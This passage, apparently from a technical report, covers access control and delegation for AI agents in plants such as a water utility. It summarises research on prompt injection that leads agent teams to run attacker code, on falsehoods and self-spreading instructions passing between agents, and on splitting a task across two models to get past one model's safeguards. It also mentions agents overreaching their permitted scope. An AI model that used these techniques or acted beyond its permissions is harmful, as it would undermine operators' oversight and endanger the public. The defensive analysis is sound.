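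Keys can still leak, so the agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also warn about stale "allow" decisions, where a system checks an agent's permissions at start-up and relies on the result for weeks. An attacker who compromises the agent in week three can then use the permissions approved at start-up. Checking each request avoids this, but the check must always be available.

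A registry lists the agents that the owner has approved and binds each to a role. Systems refuse any agent or key that isn't on the list, and the owner periodically compares the list with what is running. That comparison may find agents the owner didn't know about. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82 per cent of enterprises had such agents in their IT environments. A security company, Token Security, commissioned the survey, so the true figure could well be lower, but a registry would be worth having even if the figure were half as high.

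These checks don't show why an agent is making a request. An agent that has just read a planted instruction will still sign the random number correctly, so the permissions attached to its identity have to be narrow.

Official standards are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST set out the problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting its next steps in November, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Zhou and Zhang note that emerging industry protocols standardise authentication and coarse permissions. The fine-grained limits a plant needs still depend on the system its owner builds or buys.

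### Microsoft's system for running a cloud network

The most detailed account of such a system in service comes from Microsoft, where engineers use AI agents to help run the network that connects hundreds of data centres. One misconfigured device on that network can cause a regional outage. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company limits its agents.

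Each request carries three things: a token from the human who delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident that prompted the work and any time limit. The system works out access as an intersection:

effective access = human's permissions ∩ agent's limits ∩ current context

Suppose an operator at the water utility may read depths, change any pump's set point and change the chlorine dose. The agent's limits cover reading depths and changing pump set points. The context is an open fault on pump two. The intersection is reading depths and changing the set point of pump two. The agent cannot change the chlorine dose because its limits exclude it, even though the operator could change it by hand.

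The intersection of permissions stops the insider from using an agent to delete the firewall logs, because the insider has no right to delete them. It is weaker against prompt injection. If an agent reads a planted instruction while working on a task for a senior engineer, the instruction runs with the engineer's permissions, restricted only by the agent's own limits and the context.

Microsoft applies the limits in five layers, each narrower than the one before:

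| Layer | Microsoft's example | A water-utility equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to a security group | Only registered agents may connect |
| Tool | The network-map service, but not the service that reaches devices | The historian, but not the SCADA server |
| Function | Read device information, but not update a configuration | Read a set point, but not write one |
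| Parameter | No environment whose name begins with "prod" | Tank one only |
| Execution context | Only during an active incident, and at most ten devices | Only while a low-pressure alarm is open |

Malik and colleagues have the team that owns each tool write its rules in a file, and other reviewers must approve any change before it takes effect. This would suit a plant, where the engineers who look after the dosing unit know better than a central IT office which values are dangerous. The paper reports that the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8 days after the switch to this approach. It also concedes that the approach assumes every team has enough security expertise to write correct rules.

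Microsoft's agents can read from the core platform and network devices but can't write to either, though they may write to some telemetry and office systems. When an agent finds a repair that needs a change, it hands the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have already written, reviewed and tested. Microsoft gives playbooks narrow write permissions because they behave the same way every time.

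Riskier changes require stricter controls. A configuration change requires temporary elevated access, which lasts at most eight hours and which an agent can get only through a playbook. Some production writes require several people to approve a single operation, and agents can't start that process. This restriction is sensible because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, multi-party approval works when reviewers have different context and make largely unrelated errors, and giving agents both the action and its review weakens that protection.

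### One request allowed, one refused

The paper's sample policies are detailed enough to follow a hypothetical incident through them. An engineer investigating lost traffic at a data centre called dc2 asks an agent for help. The agent requests information about one router from the network-map service, and the system makes six checks, one for the identity and one for each layer:

1. The engineer's token is fresh and the agent's identity is valid.
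2. The requester belongs to the required security group.
3. The role may use the network-map service.
4. The role's list of functions includes reading device information.
5. The data centre's name begins with "dc2", and the policy allows dc1, dc2 and dc3.
6. An incident is open and the request falls inside its time window.

The request goes through, and the record links it to both the agent and the engineer.

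The agent now concludes that a bad router setting is causing the traffic loss, and it asks the same service to update the configuration in production. This request passes the first three checks and fails the fourth, because the agent's role allows only read functions. If someone had given the agent the writer's role by mistake, the fifth check would still have refused the request, because the sample policy for that role rejects any environment whose name begins with "prod-". The system returns the most specific reason for the refusal without revealing the rest of the permissions. The agent can then propose a playbook that corrects this kind of setting, and the playbook runs under its own identity and checks.

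Refusals like this are routine. Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly try to use tools outside their declared scope because they hallucinate capabilities they don't have, much as Joo and Kim's agents kept trying to change the chilled-water set point. Most refusals came from checks on parameters, and a rule that only restricted functions would have allowed those requests.

### What eight months of results are worth

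The system governed more than 20 agents over eight months. Malik and colleagues report that no unauthorised writes occurred and that the system blocked all 47 privilege-escalation attempts they detected. The checks added 3.2 milliseconds of delay on average and 8.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, and refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge such systems by wrongful refusals and delay as well as by attacks stopped. Few papers on agents report those figures from a system in daily use.

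The paper evaluates a system its authors built, which is normal for this kind of paper but a reason for some caution. A bigger problem is that Microsoft denied its agents write access to production by design. The absence of unauthorised writes therefore shows that the enforcement held, but it is little evidence of how the agents would behave with more access.

It also leaves out authorised mistakes, such as when an agent picks the wrong playbook and causes a write that every check permits. A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), reports that the wider system took action when none was needed in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, with no effect visible to customers. The same paper describes an "execution agent" that obtains authorisation tokens, applies fixes to the infrastructure in sequence and adapts when one partly fails. That is hard to reconcile with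 agents that can't write to devices. The two accounts are consistent if the execution agent works entirely through playbooks, though a fixed playbook leaves little room for adapting.

The 47 blocked attempts are a small sample. A system that let one attempt in 16 through would still have about a 5 per cent chance of blocking 47 in a row. The count also excludes undetected attempts, and many of the detected ones may have been agents overreaching by accident. A determined attacker would test the system harder.

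The volume of work behind these results is also unclear. The abstract mentions thousands of operations a day by agents and playbooks together, while the results list 450 agent operations a day and 1,474 playbook runs over the measurement period. The abstract's figure may count each step inside a playbook.

For a plant, the delay hardly matters, because nothing that needs an answer within 8 milliseconds should depend on a language model, but the wrongful refusals might matter. At 450 operations a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent means about 1.35 refusals a day, and an average doesn't show whether they happen in quiet periods or during an incident. Mistakes are also easier to reverse in a cloud network than in a plant. Malik's companion paper describes saving each device's configuration before a change and restoring it automatically if the change fails, but restoring a water plant's settings wouldn't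 undo the effects on water it had already supplied.

Microsoft's results are good evidence that fine-grained checks can run fast enough across a real organisation without refusing too much work. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents would be safe if they were allowed to move equipment.

### Fitting permissions to the task

Microsoft ties an agent's limits to its role, and the context can only narrow them. Several other designs start from the task. MiniScope, as Zhou and Zhang describe it, selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan, and an intermediary holds the reusable credentials so that the agent never sees them. An agent that plans only to read gets no permission to write. How tightly this approach limits an agent depends on how finely the underlying software divides its permissions. If a SCADA product offers only "view" and "control everything", an agent that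 needs to change one set point must be given control of everything.

Progent instead checks each tool call and its arguments against programmable rules, and requires approval before anyone widens the rules. CapScope, which *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) summarises, uses trusted input to set a ceiling on permissions for the whole task, and keeps the agent's permissions outside the text the model reads. If the duty manager asks for a summary of the morning's emails, the ceiling might be "read the inbox, write a summary". An instruction planted in an email can't raise the ceiling, because emails aren't trusted input.

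These designs suit offices, where each request differs from the last. They are a less obvious choice for a plant, where work repeats and engineers can write the limits once, test them and leave them unchanged. Deriving permissions for each task creates a new chance of error each time, particularly when a language model derives them, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* acknowledges that estimates can be too narrow or too broad. A sensible combination would be fixed outer limits in Microsoft's style, with a ceiling for each task inside them.

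GE Vernova took most of the choices away from the model in an assistant that explains control logic to operators at two gas power plants. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) reports that an earlier version let an agent plan its own use of eight predefined operations. In the deployed version, fixed software retrieves the technical evidence, and the language model only interprets some requests and explains the results, which leaves very little to authorise. The assistant is also less flexible, but the company evidently accepted this because a wrong explanation could mislead people during an incident.

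*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* objects to basing authority on policies, tasks or users' wishes without checking whether the evidence behind a permission still holds, as most of these designs do. Suppose the utility tests its pumping agent for three months and then grants it a set-point permission. The vendor replaces the model in the fourth month. The permission remains in force, even though the tests were run on the old model. A simple remedy is to tie each permission to a model version and let it lapse when the version changes.

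### A permitted command at the wrong moment

Permissions usually describe commands, but the danger of a command often depends on the state of the plant. Stopping pump three is harmless when both tanks are full, but it could leave the hydrants dry during a large fire if pump two is out for maintenance. Microsoft's context layer catches some of these cases, such as a change that touches too many devices, and Malik's companion paper adds a check that there is enough redundancy to do without the device. But the parameter rules only match patterns in text, so a rule on the words "pump three" can't take into account whether there is a fire. Malik and colleagues admit that such patterns can't express every constraint on meaning.

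*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) proposes checking the predicted consequences of an agent's commands to a power grid. The agent has no credentials for the equipment. It proposes a command in a fixed format, and ordinary software calculates the resulting state of the grid. The software releases the command only if the format is correct and the predicted state is safe, meaning that the network stays connected, no line carries more than its rated flow, every generator stays within its limits, and cuts to customers' supply stay within a set limit. Otherwise the software withholds the command, and a human operator or a separately certified controller receives a list of the limits it would have broken.

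Rafy tested this in simulation on a standard 14-node model grid. A random generator, used in place of a manipulated agent, made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A check on format alone released all 421 because every command was correctly formed. A filter that searched the text for signs of attack released 210. The consequence check released none and typically took well under a millisecond.

That zero is less impressive than it looks, as Rafy says, because the same model both labelled commands as unsafe and decided whether to release them. The more useful tests introduced errors into the model. When actual loads differed from measured loads by up to 20 per cent, the check accepted 5.63 per cent of unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20 per cent less than the model assumed, it accepted 30.09 per cent. Even a 5 per cent overestimate of the lines' capacity let through about one unsafe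 command in ten. Overestimating capacity has a larger effect because it makes every line look safer, while errors in the loads partly cancel out.

An owner can compensate by entering cautious ratings, but will then refuse more commands that would have been fine. The tests also covered only single commands, not harmful sequences of commands, and left out voltage limits and how a grid behaves in the seconds after a switch opens.

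For the water utility, a check of this kind would predict both tank levels an hour ahead and refuse any set point that would draw on the firefighting reserve. A tank is much simpler to model than a grid, so the prediction should be more accurate, provided somebody tells the software when a fire has started. Some useful checks on state need no model. The software in front of Joo and Kim's air-handling plant also checks whether a person has recently written to the plant before it accepts a command. This rule can stop an agent from undoing a change that an operator has just made by hand for reasons the agent may not know.

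### Two in the morning, nobody logged in

If the main bursts at two in the morning and no human has delegated anything to the agent, the human's part of Microsoft's intersection is empty. The whole intersection is then empty too, so the agent has no access, however good its plan is. Malik and colleagues list as a limitation that the delegating human needs an active session, which makes agents harder to use after hours. Leaving a session open overnight is a tempting shortcut that would restore the agent's access, but the log would then list an engineer who was asleep as the authority for everything the agent did.

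The alternative is to give the agent some authority of its own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* distinguishes authority that a user delegates from authority that an organisation issues directly to an agent's identity. For the night shift, the utility could issue the agent permission to read the sensors and telephone the engineer on call, but not to move equipment. The engineer would then log in from home, look at the evidence, and either close the valve or delegate that one action to the agent for half an hour. This replaces the engineer's forty-minute drive with a few minutes at a laptop, but it requires remote access to the control system, which attackers could also use.

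Someone must decide in advance what happens if the engineer doesn't answer. If closing the valve by mistake would be tolerable, engineers can set up fixed logic to close it based on flow and pressure readings, without an agent.

People also need a way to bypass the permission system in case it fails. A break-glass account gives a person emergency access outside the normal checks. Zero trust, a security design that checks every request regardless of where on the network it comes from, could easily lock operators out when they urgently need access. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, calls emergency access "non-negotiable". It asks for procedures documented in advance and suggests break-glass accounts with limited lifespans and strict auditing.

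*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design in which a certified operator signs an emergency request and a software broker verifies the signature. The broker executes the request only if a separate emergency policy allows it, then raises an alert and makes a permanent record. The software that runs the agents has no access to the operator's credentials. Similarly, Microsoft's human operators can reach devices directly only through break-glass (emergency) access, and its agents can't reach them directly at all.

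Even emergency requests fail if the broker is down. A plant should therefore also keep a way to operate equipment without software, such as a handwheel on the valve and somebody who knows where it is.

### A controller that cannot tell who is asking

Many PLCs can't check an agent's certificate. In guidance that MeriTalk quotes, CISA says that many OT owners still use older industrial protocols without basic authentication. A PLC on such a protocol executes any correctly formed command, whoever sent it.

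The check then has to happen before a command reaches the PLC. The utility can place a gateway in front of the PLC that authenticates the agent, applies its permissions and passes accepted commands on in the old protocol. CISA and its partners recommend compensating controls of this kind above the device, and describe separate read and write permissions for individual data points within a PLC. With such permissions, the agent could read every value in the pumping station's controller but write only one. Microsoft's agents likewise reach network devices only through a proxy.

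Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* points out that a gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. Rafy's proof that no unsafe command gets through likewise formally requires that every command pass through the check and that the equipment execute only what the check releases. An old PLC fails the second requirement on its own, because it would also execute commands from a contractor's laptop plugged into the same network. The utility has to use firewall rules and locked cabinets to make the gateway the only route to the PLC, and the agent's permissions are only as reliable as those measures.

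The gateway also becomes a target, since whoever controls it can command the pumps. It should not run a language model, and it should do as little as possible beyond checking and forwarding commands. Only engineers should be able to change its rules.

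## Authority and trust between interacting agents

A gateway in front of a PLC can confirm that a command came from the water utility's control agent and that the agent has permission to issue it, but it can't determine what prompted the command. The control agent may have acted on a suggestion from a planning agent, which may have taken it from a contractor's report, and neither the planning agent nor the contractor has permission to operate a pump.

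### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call multi-agent security non-compositional and attribute this to four features of groups. Agents hold different information, so the control agent may not know that a depth figure came from a customer's email. Connections between agents can turn a small local disturbance into a large one. A group can do things that no member can do alone. Agents also coordinate through shared records, such as a maintenance calendar, so an attacker can mislead all of them from a single place.

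An experiment by Jones and colleagues, described in the same paper, shows that two models can together do a task that each usually fails at alone. The researchers tried to get models to write code with a security hole. A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them each succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the job to the capable model and the objectionable parts to the weaker one, the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time, a risk that tests of either model alone would have missed.

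Few experiments compare a team of agents with a single agent under attack. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. Of 21 evaluations that tested attacks that also have a single-agent counterpart, only six ran a single agent for comparison. The other 15 show that an attack works on a team, but not whether a single agent would have done any better. The review also notes that interaction can make a system safer. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe threats that multi-agent systems make possible, many of which have not yet been seen much in practice.

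### How errors and instructions spread

The best evidence concerns the second feature, small disturbances that spread. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three popular software kits for building teams of agents. A malicious web page got the teams to run an attacker's code 45 to 64 per cent of the time, averaged across models, and every time for some combinations. The attack worked even when the individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection, and in several cases after one of them had refused to act. It disguised the attacker's request as a routine status report, which the coordinating agent accepted because it came from a member of the team.

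*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how an ordinary mistake spreads through a team of agents. The study gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of six agent frameworks every agent did, including in teams that had an agent assigned to review the work. The test was severe because the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, where a false statement carries the most weight. But the rest of the team accepted it on the basis of another agent's message alone.

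The paper models the spread in the way epidemiologists model a disease. If sᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i relies on the false claim in round t, then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one message passes the claim on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. Early on, the error grows if βρ > δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) measures how densely the agents are connected. When three agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 2. For teams that communicate this way, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so βρ is 0.74, about thirty times δ.

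The low δ is the worrying part, because it means agents hardly ever dropped the error once they had it. A strictly one-way chain has a ρ of zero, so the threshold doesn't apply, but an error can reach the end of the chain without being amplified. With the paper's estimated β of 0.92 for layered teams, a false claim would survive two handoffs about 85 per cent of the time.

The wording of a planted falsehood and the position of the agent that received it both made a large difference. A falsehood usually failed when it was presented as a bare statement. When the researchers presented it as company policy, it corrupted the final result in 85 to 100 per cent of runs in five kits and in 32 to 52 per cent in the sixth. In two kits where one agent directs the rest, an error planted in the directing agent infected the whole team, while the same error planted in a worker produced infection rates of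 9.7 and 15.9 per cent.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) appears to show the opposite. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, holding tools and computing budgets equal. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. The two results are consistent if a coordinator filters out its workers' mistakes but passes its own on to the team. In that case, an owner should focus most of the checking on the coordinator.

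The same study found that every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent, on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Many plant procedures have that form. A utility that gives such a procedure to one agent may get better results and have no delegation to secure.

Instructions can also spread by telling each agent to pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six coding agents an ideology to promote, with only a messaging tool to promote it. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those built on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread more easily. When the first agent could reach only one colleague, who had to pass the idea on, the idea mostly spread no further than that colleague.

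In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and their working memory was wiped between meetings, so an instruction could survive only in files. The first agent passed on its instruction in 61 per cent of meetings. Agents that had copied it into the file they load at every start passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings, compared with 17 per cent for agents that had stored it elsewhere. At 55 per cent, an instruction keeps spreading if each agent meets more than about 1.8 others (1/0.55). In a plant, therefore, no agent should be able to edit its own start-up instructions.

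The researchers had to breed these instructions over many generations, and the same methods failed on a simulated social network. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even to instructions bred to defeat it. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which seems fair. A utility should add the warning because it is easy to add, but it probably won't help against a false tank level, which contains no instruction to pass it on.

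All of this happened in software. The study closest to physical equipment is *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), which planted an instruction for one robot in a team of three. When the instruction was for the first robot listed in the model's prompt, it affected each of the other two in 60 per cent of runs. When it was for the last robot listed, it affected neither of the others. Each figure comes from about five runs, so only the direction of the effect deserves much attention.

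### A request the planner has no right to make

Suppose the water utility has two agents. A planning agent is allowed to read tank levels and open maintenance tickets. A control agent is allowed to do both and also change pump settings. A contractor's report contains the instruction "pump three should now stop at 3 metres", which is wrong, either by accident or by design. An operator asks the planning agent to act on the report, and the planning agent asks the control agent to change the setting.

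Under implicit trust, the control agent accepts the planning agent's request because it comes from another agent on the internal network. The certificate is valid and the command is permitted, so the gateway lets the command through and the pump's setting changes. The planning agent has in effect changed the setting, which its own permissions forbid.

The alternative is to follow authority along the delegation chain, the sequence by which a person or agent hands a task, and some authority, to further agents. Microsoft's rule for one person and one agent extends naturally to any number:

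authority of the chain = operator's permissions ∩ planning agent's permissions ∩ control agent's permissions

| | Read levels | Open tickets | Change pump settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Control agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The whole chain | Yes | Yes | No |

The request now fails, even though the operator and the control agent both have the permission. Adding another agent can never enlarge the intersection of permissions, so nobody gains authority by passing a task along. The gateway should compute the intersection, because a planted instruction might cause a language model to skip that step.

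Without the rule, the control agent is a confused deputy, like the patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Hardy. Triedman and colleagues apply it to the agents in their experiment, which presented an attacker's requests as their own trusted output.

The procurement agent in the guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is also a confused deputy. Other agents have come to trust its output, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can use its excessive access to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

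The intersection rule would help there only if the minor tool counted as a link in the chain, with narrow permissions of its own, and the gateway could identify each link. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that in most current deployments, agents reuse the account of a person or a service. If both of the utility's agents share an account, the gateway can identify only one principal, so it has no second set of permissions to intersect with the first.

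A harder objection is that the rule makes the planning agent rather useless, since it can't plan pumping if it can never cause a pump to change. The utility can let the planning agent send its proposal to the operator, who may then instruct the control agent directly. That starts a new chain without the planning agent, and its safety depends on the operator reading the proposal. Or the utility can give the planning agent a small pump permission, perhaps to move the level at which a pump stops by 20 centimetres. A planted instruction could then move the level by the same amount, but engineers can judge the effect of that change in advance.

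### A correct action on a false reading

Most utilities would want the control agent to work without an operator's request each time. Suppose the operator gives it standing authority to keep the tanks between 3.5 and 5.5 metres. The planning agent is no longer in the chain and only supplies information. If it reports that tank one stands at 5.5 metres when the true depth is 3.1, the control agent stops the pump, as it should for a full tank, and the tank keeps emptying. Every permission check passes because the control agent had the authority to stop the pump.

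This gives an attacker a way around the intersection rule. A request to stop the pump would fail at the gateway, but a statement that the tank is full gets the same result and needs no permission. A false statement may also be an accident, such as a figure copied from yesterday's table. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such errors take hold when agents treat one another's output as established, take repeated claims as confirmed, and store unchecked claims in memory for later use.

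The simplest protection is for the control agent to read the depth from the sensor, through the PLC, and ignore any depth reported by another agent. Ordinary software can also test whether a reading is possible. If the sensor showed 3.1 metres ten minutes ago, and all three pumps can raise the level by at most 25 centimetres in that time, a report of 5.5 metres is false, whoever sent it.

Some information can't be checked against a sensor, such as a contractor's statement that pump two is back in service. The utility can instead track its provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it on the way. *SafeFlow* (2026) attaches labels to a request and follows them through messages, delegations and tool calls. It combines the results into one graph, which can reveal dangerous combinations of steps that no single agent would notice.

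Xie and colleagues built a similar layer that splits each message into single claims. It passes claims that follow from confirmed ones and sends back claims that contradict them. It marks the rest as uncertain or checks them against outside evidence, depending on how much checking the owner allows. The layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. This is much better than in teams where the error reached every agent, but a failure rate of up to 11 per cent is far too high if the layer is the only safeguard for a pump.

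Labels are easily lost when text is reworded, which language models do constantly, and Yang and colleagues count rewording among the hardest things for such systems to track. A plant can avoid much of this problem by keeping measurements out of prose. It can send a depth reading as a fixed record containing the value, the sensor's number, the time and a signature from the gateway nearest the sensor, and the control agent's software can reject a depth that arrives in any other form. Even a valid record proves only where the reading came from, so a fouled sensor can still produce a wrong depth in a correctly signed record.

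Such checks can also make agents less useful. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which found that defences against instructions that spread between agents can make the agents worse at working together. For example, an agent that doubts every message will also doubt a true report that a water main has burst.

### Grants that expire and roles that stay apart

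The agencies' guidance says that agents should never change their own privileges, and should not start an unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a recorded grant chain. A grant chain is the written form of a delegation chain. For the night shift at the water utility it might contain two entries:

1. At 22:00 the operator lets the planning agent arrange a refill of tank two, using pumps one and three, until 06:00.
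2. At 01:15 the planning agent passes the use of pump three to the control agent, for the same refill, until 01:45.

This example assumes that the utility has given the planning agent limited pump permissions. Each party signs its entry, and each entry refers to the one before. When the control agent asks to start pump three, the gateway checks the signatures and confirms that neither grant has expired and that the second is no broader and lasts no longer than the first. The gateway rejects any request for pump two and any request made after 01:45.

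Software can compare times and pump numbers exactly, but it can't compare purposes that way. Yang and colleagues describe the recurring failure in delegation as a loss of origin, purpose or scope along the way, and they list preserving a person's intent through several rewordings as an open problem. If the control agent runs pump three to flush a pipe, the gateway will probably allow the command because it is within the agent's scope, even though flushing is not the purpose the agent was given.

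Expiry needs some care in a plant because a grant can end while a physical job is still running. If the grant expires after the pump has started but before the tank is full, the agent can no longer stop the pump. The PLC therefore needs its own set tank level at which it stops the pump, and engineers should decide in advance what state the equipment returns to when a grant ends.

The agencies also recommend separate Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator roles. At the utility, a reader would handle emails, manuals and contractors' reports but have no access to equipment. An orchestrator would divide up the work. An actuator would send commands to the gateway but never receive text from outside.

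Giving agents separate roles adds little security if messages still flow freely between them. The teams of agents that Triedman and colleagues attacked already had one agent for reading files and another for running code, and the coordinating agent carried the attack from the first to the second. The system also has to limit what one role can pass to the next. If the file-reading agent can send only a form with a few fields, such as equipment number, fault code and date, most planted instructions can't get through, although a false fault code still can.

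### Approval by several agents

For actions of moderate stakes, the guidance accepts agreement among several agents in place of a person's approval. Suppose three reviewing agents each miss 10 per cent of bad commands, and a command needs the consent of all three. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of bad commands will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

A utility that uses three copies of one model as reviewers should expect them to make many of the same mistakes. If one copy overlooks the danger of stopping a pump during a fire, the others probably will too. Together they may miss nearly 10 per cent of such dangers, about as many as one copy would miss alone.

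Real reviewers fall somewhere between, and a little overlap does a lot of damage. Let c be the share of bad commands that lie in a blind spot common to all three, and let q be the chance that a reviewer misses any other bad command. Then

- each reviewer misses c + (1 − c)q
- all three miss c + (1 − c)q³

If c is 1 per cent and each reviewer misses 10 per cent overall, q is about 9.1 per cent and the three jointly miss about 1.1 per cent. That is about eleven times the 0.1 per cent expected from independent reviewers, even though only a tenth of each reviewer's misses are shared. If half are shared, the joint rate is about 5 per cent. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring the joint rate below c.

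The voting rule also affects how many bad commands get through. Independent reviewers miss 2.8 per cent of them if two votes out of three are enough, but only 0.1 per cent if all three must agree. Requiring unanimity also blocks more good commands. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them, the three together refuse 5.9 per cent. The extra refusals are probably acceptable when the command changes a chlorine dose, but may not be when it opens a valve in an emergency.

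An attacker will look for a weakness that the reviewing agents share, or take over one of them. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied systems in which a manager gives one task to several agents and combines their answers. Attackers who controlled some of the agents could manipulate the combined answer when the manager used the usual methods, and in some tests they succeeded every time. The paper proposes choosing the answer that most resembles a sufficiently large group of the others, a method that withstood every attack tested.

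That rule assumes that most of the agents are honest, and it favours agreement. It would do badly with three copies of one model, because their wrong answers would be as similar as their right ones. It could also discard the answer of the only reviewer that noticed a fire. In deciding whether to block a dangerous command, one well-founded refusal should outweigh two similar approvals.

Reviewers must differ in real ways to be independent. Using models from different developers helps, but Yang and colleagues point out that shared prompts and sources also produce agreement that looks like evidence. If three different models all read the planning agent's false depth, they will all approve stopping the pump. Instead, one reviewer could read the sensor, another could read the maintenance calendar, and the third could be an ordinary program that calculates the tank level an hour ahead. The program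 probably adds the most, because planted text can't persuade it.

An owner can measure the overlap by giving all the reviewers the same set of known bad commands and counting how many get past every one. It takes a large set. Even with no joint misses at all, the utility would need about 3,000 commands to be 95 per cent confident that the joint rate is below 0.1 per cent. (Agents could also coordinate covertly, which is harder to detect than a shared blind spot.)

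### Agents from other companies

So far the utility has owned every agent and could inspect, change or switch off any of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and each loses what the report calls "unilateral reach". In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure where no one is in charge.

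The utility enters the second situation when its electricity supplier offers cheaper power in exchange for flexible pumping. The supplier's agent asks the utility's planning agent to pump less between 17:00 and 20:00. The utility can't read the supplier agent's instructions, see who else writes to it, or repair it if something goes wrong. It also doesn't know the agent's full permissions, so it can't complete the intersection of permissions. It can only decide which actions a request from this supplier is allowed to trigger.

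Attestation, which the guidance describes as proof that an agent is running expected and unmodified code, gives the utility some assurance about the supplier's agent. Typically, a security chip in the supplier's server computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads, then signs the fingerprint together with a new random number, as in the historian's identity check. The utility compares the fingerprint with a list that both companies have agreed on. A tampered copy produces a different fingerprint.

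This rules out an impostor and some kinds of tampering, but an unmodified agent can still pass on a planted instruction that it has read. If the agent calls a language model on a third company's computers, the fingerprint may not cover the model. The two companies also need a procedure for updating the list every time the supplier changes its software, or the utility will refuse genuine requests.

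Revocation withdraws an agent's access. When the utility removes the supplier's agent from its registry, its systems refuse the agent's next request. A system that checks only a credential's expiry time may keep accepting the agent until the credential expires, which is another reason to check every request against the registry.

Revocation also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Yang and colleagues write that "containment is not recovery", because memories, files and authority passed to other agents can remain after revocation. After cutting off the supplier's agent, the utility would still have to find the plans based on its messages, cancel any grants that came from them and check the pump settings. A grant chain makes that search much shorter. The supplier's other customers may need to do the same, and the utility can't do it for them.

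There is almost no evidence on whether any of this works between companies. Of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 used a fixed set of agents, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents by existing ones, under a single administrator. The evaluations therefore provide little evidence on how an unfamiliar agent should gain trust, or how a group should remove an agent that has lost it.

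Until better tests exist, a utility can treat an outside agent much like an outside email, as a source of information with no authority. The supplier's agent could fill in a form with a start time, an end time and a number of kilowatts. Fixed software at the utility would then compare the request with the forecast tank levels and the firefighting reserve, and accept it only if both tanks would stay above their limits without that power.

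## Audit records that can explain an incident

Some harmful commands will pass every check, even with narrow permissions and fixed forms. Investigators then depend on what the plant recorded at the time.

Suppose that at 02:14 one night, pump two at the water utility speeds up from 1,420 to 1,700 revolutions per minute (rpm), 15 per cent above its rated speed of 1,480 rpm. A pump's power demand rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so the motor draws about 50 per cent more power than at its rated speed. Eleven minutes later a vibration switch stops the pump, but a bearing has already failed. Shortly before the incident, four of the utility's agents had exchanged messages: a reader agent that turns contractors' reports into forms, a forecasting agent, a planning agent, and the control agent that sends commands to the gateway.

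### What an investigator has to find out

A log is whatever a program records as it runs. An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record that lets an investigator reconstruct what happened and who authorized it. An explanation is an account of why an agent chose an action, and attribution means establishing which agents and people caused an outcome.

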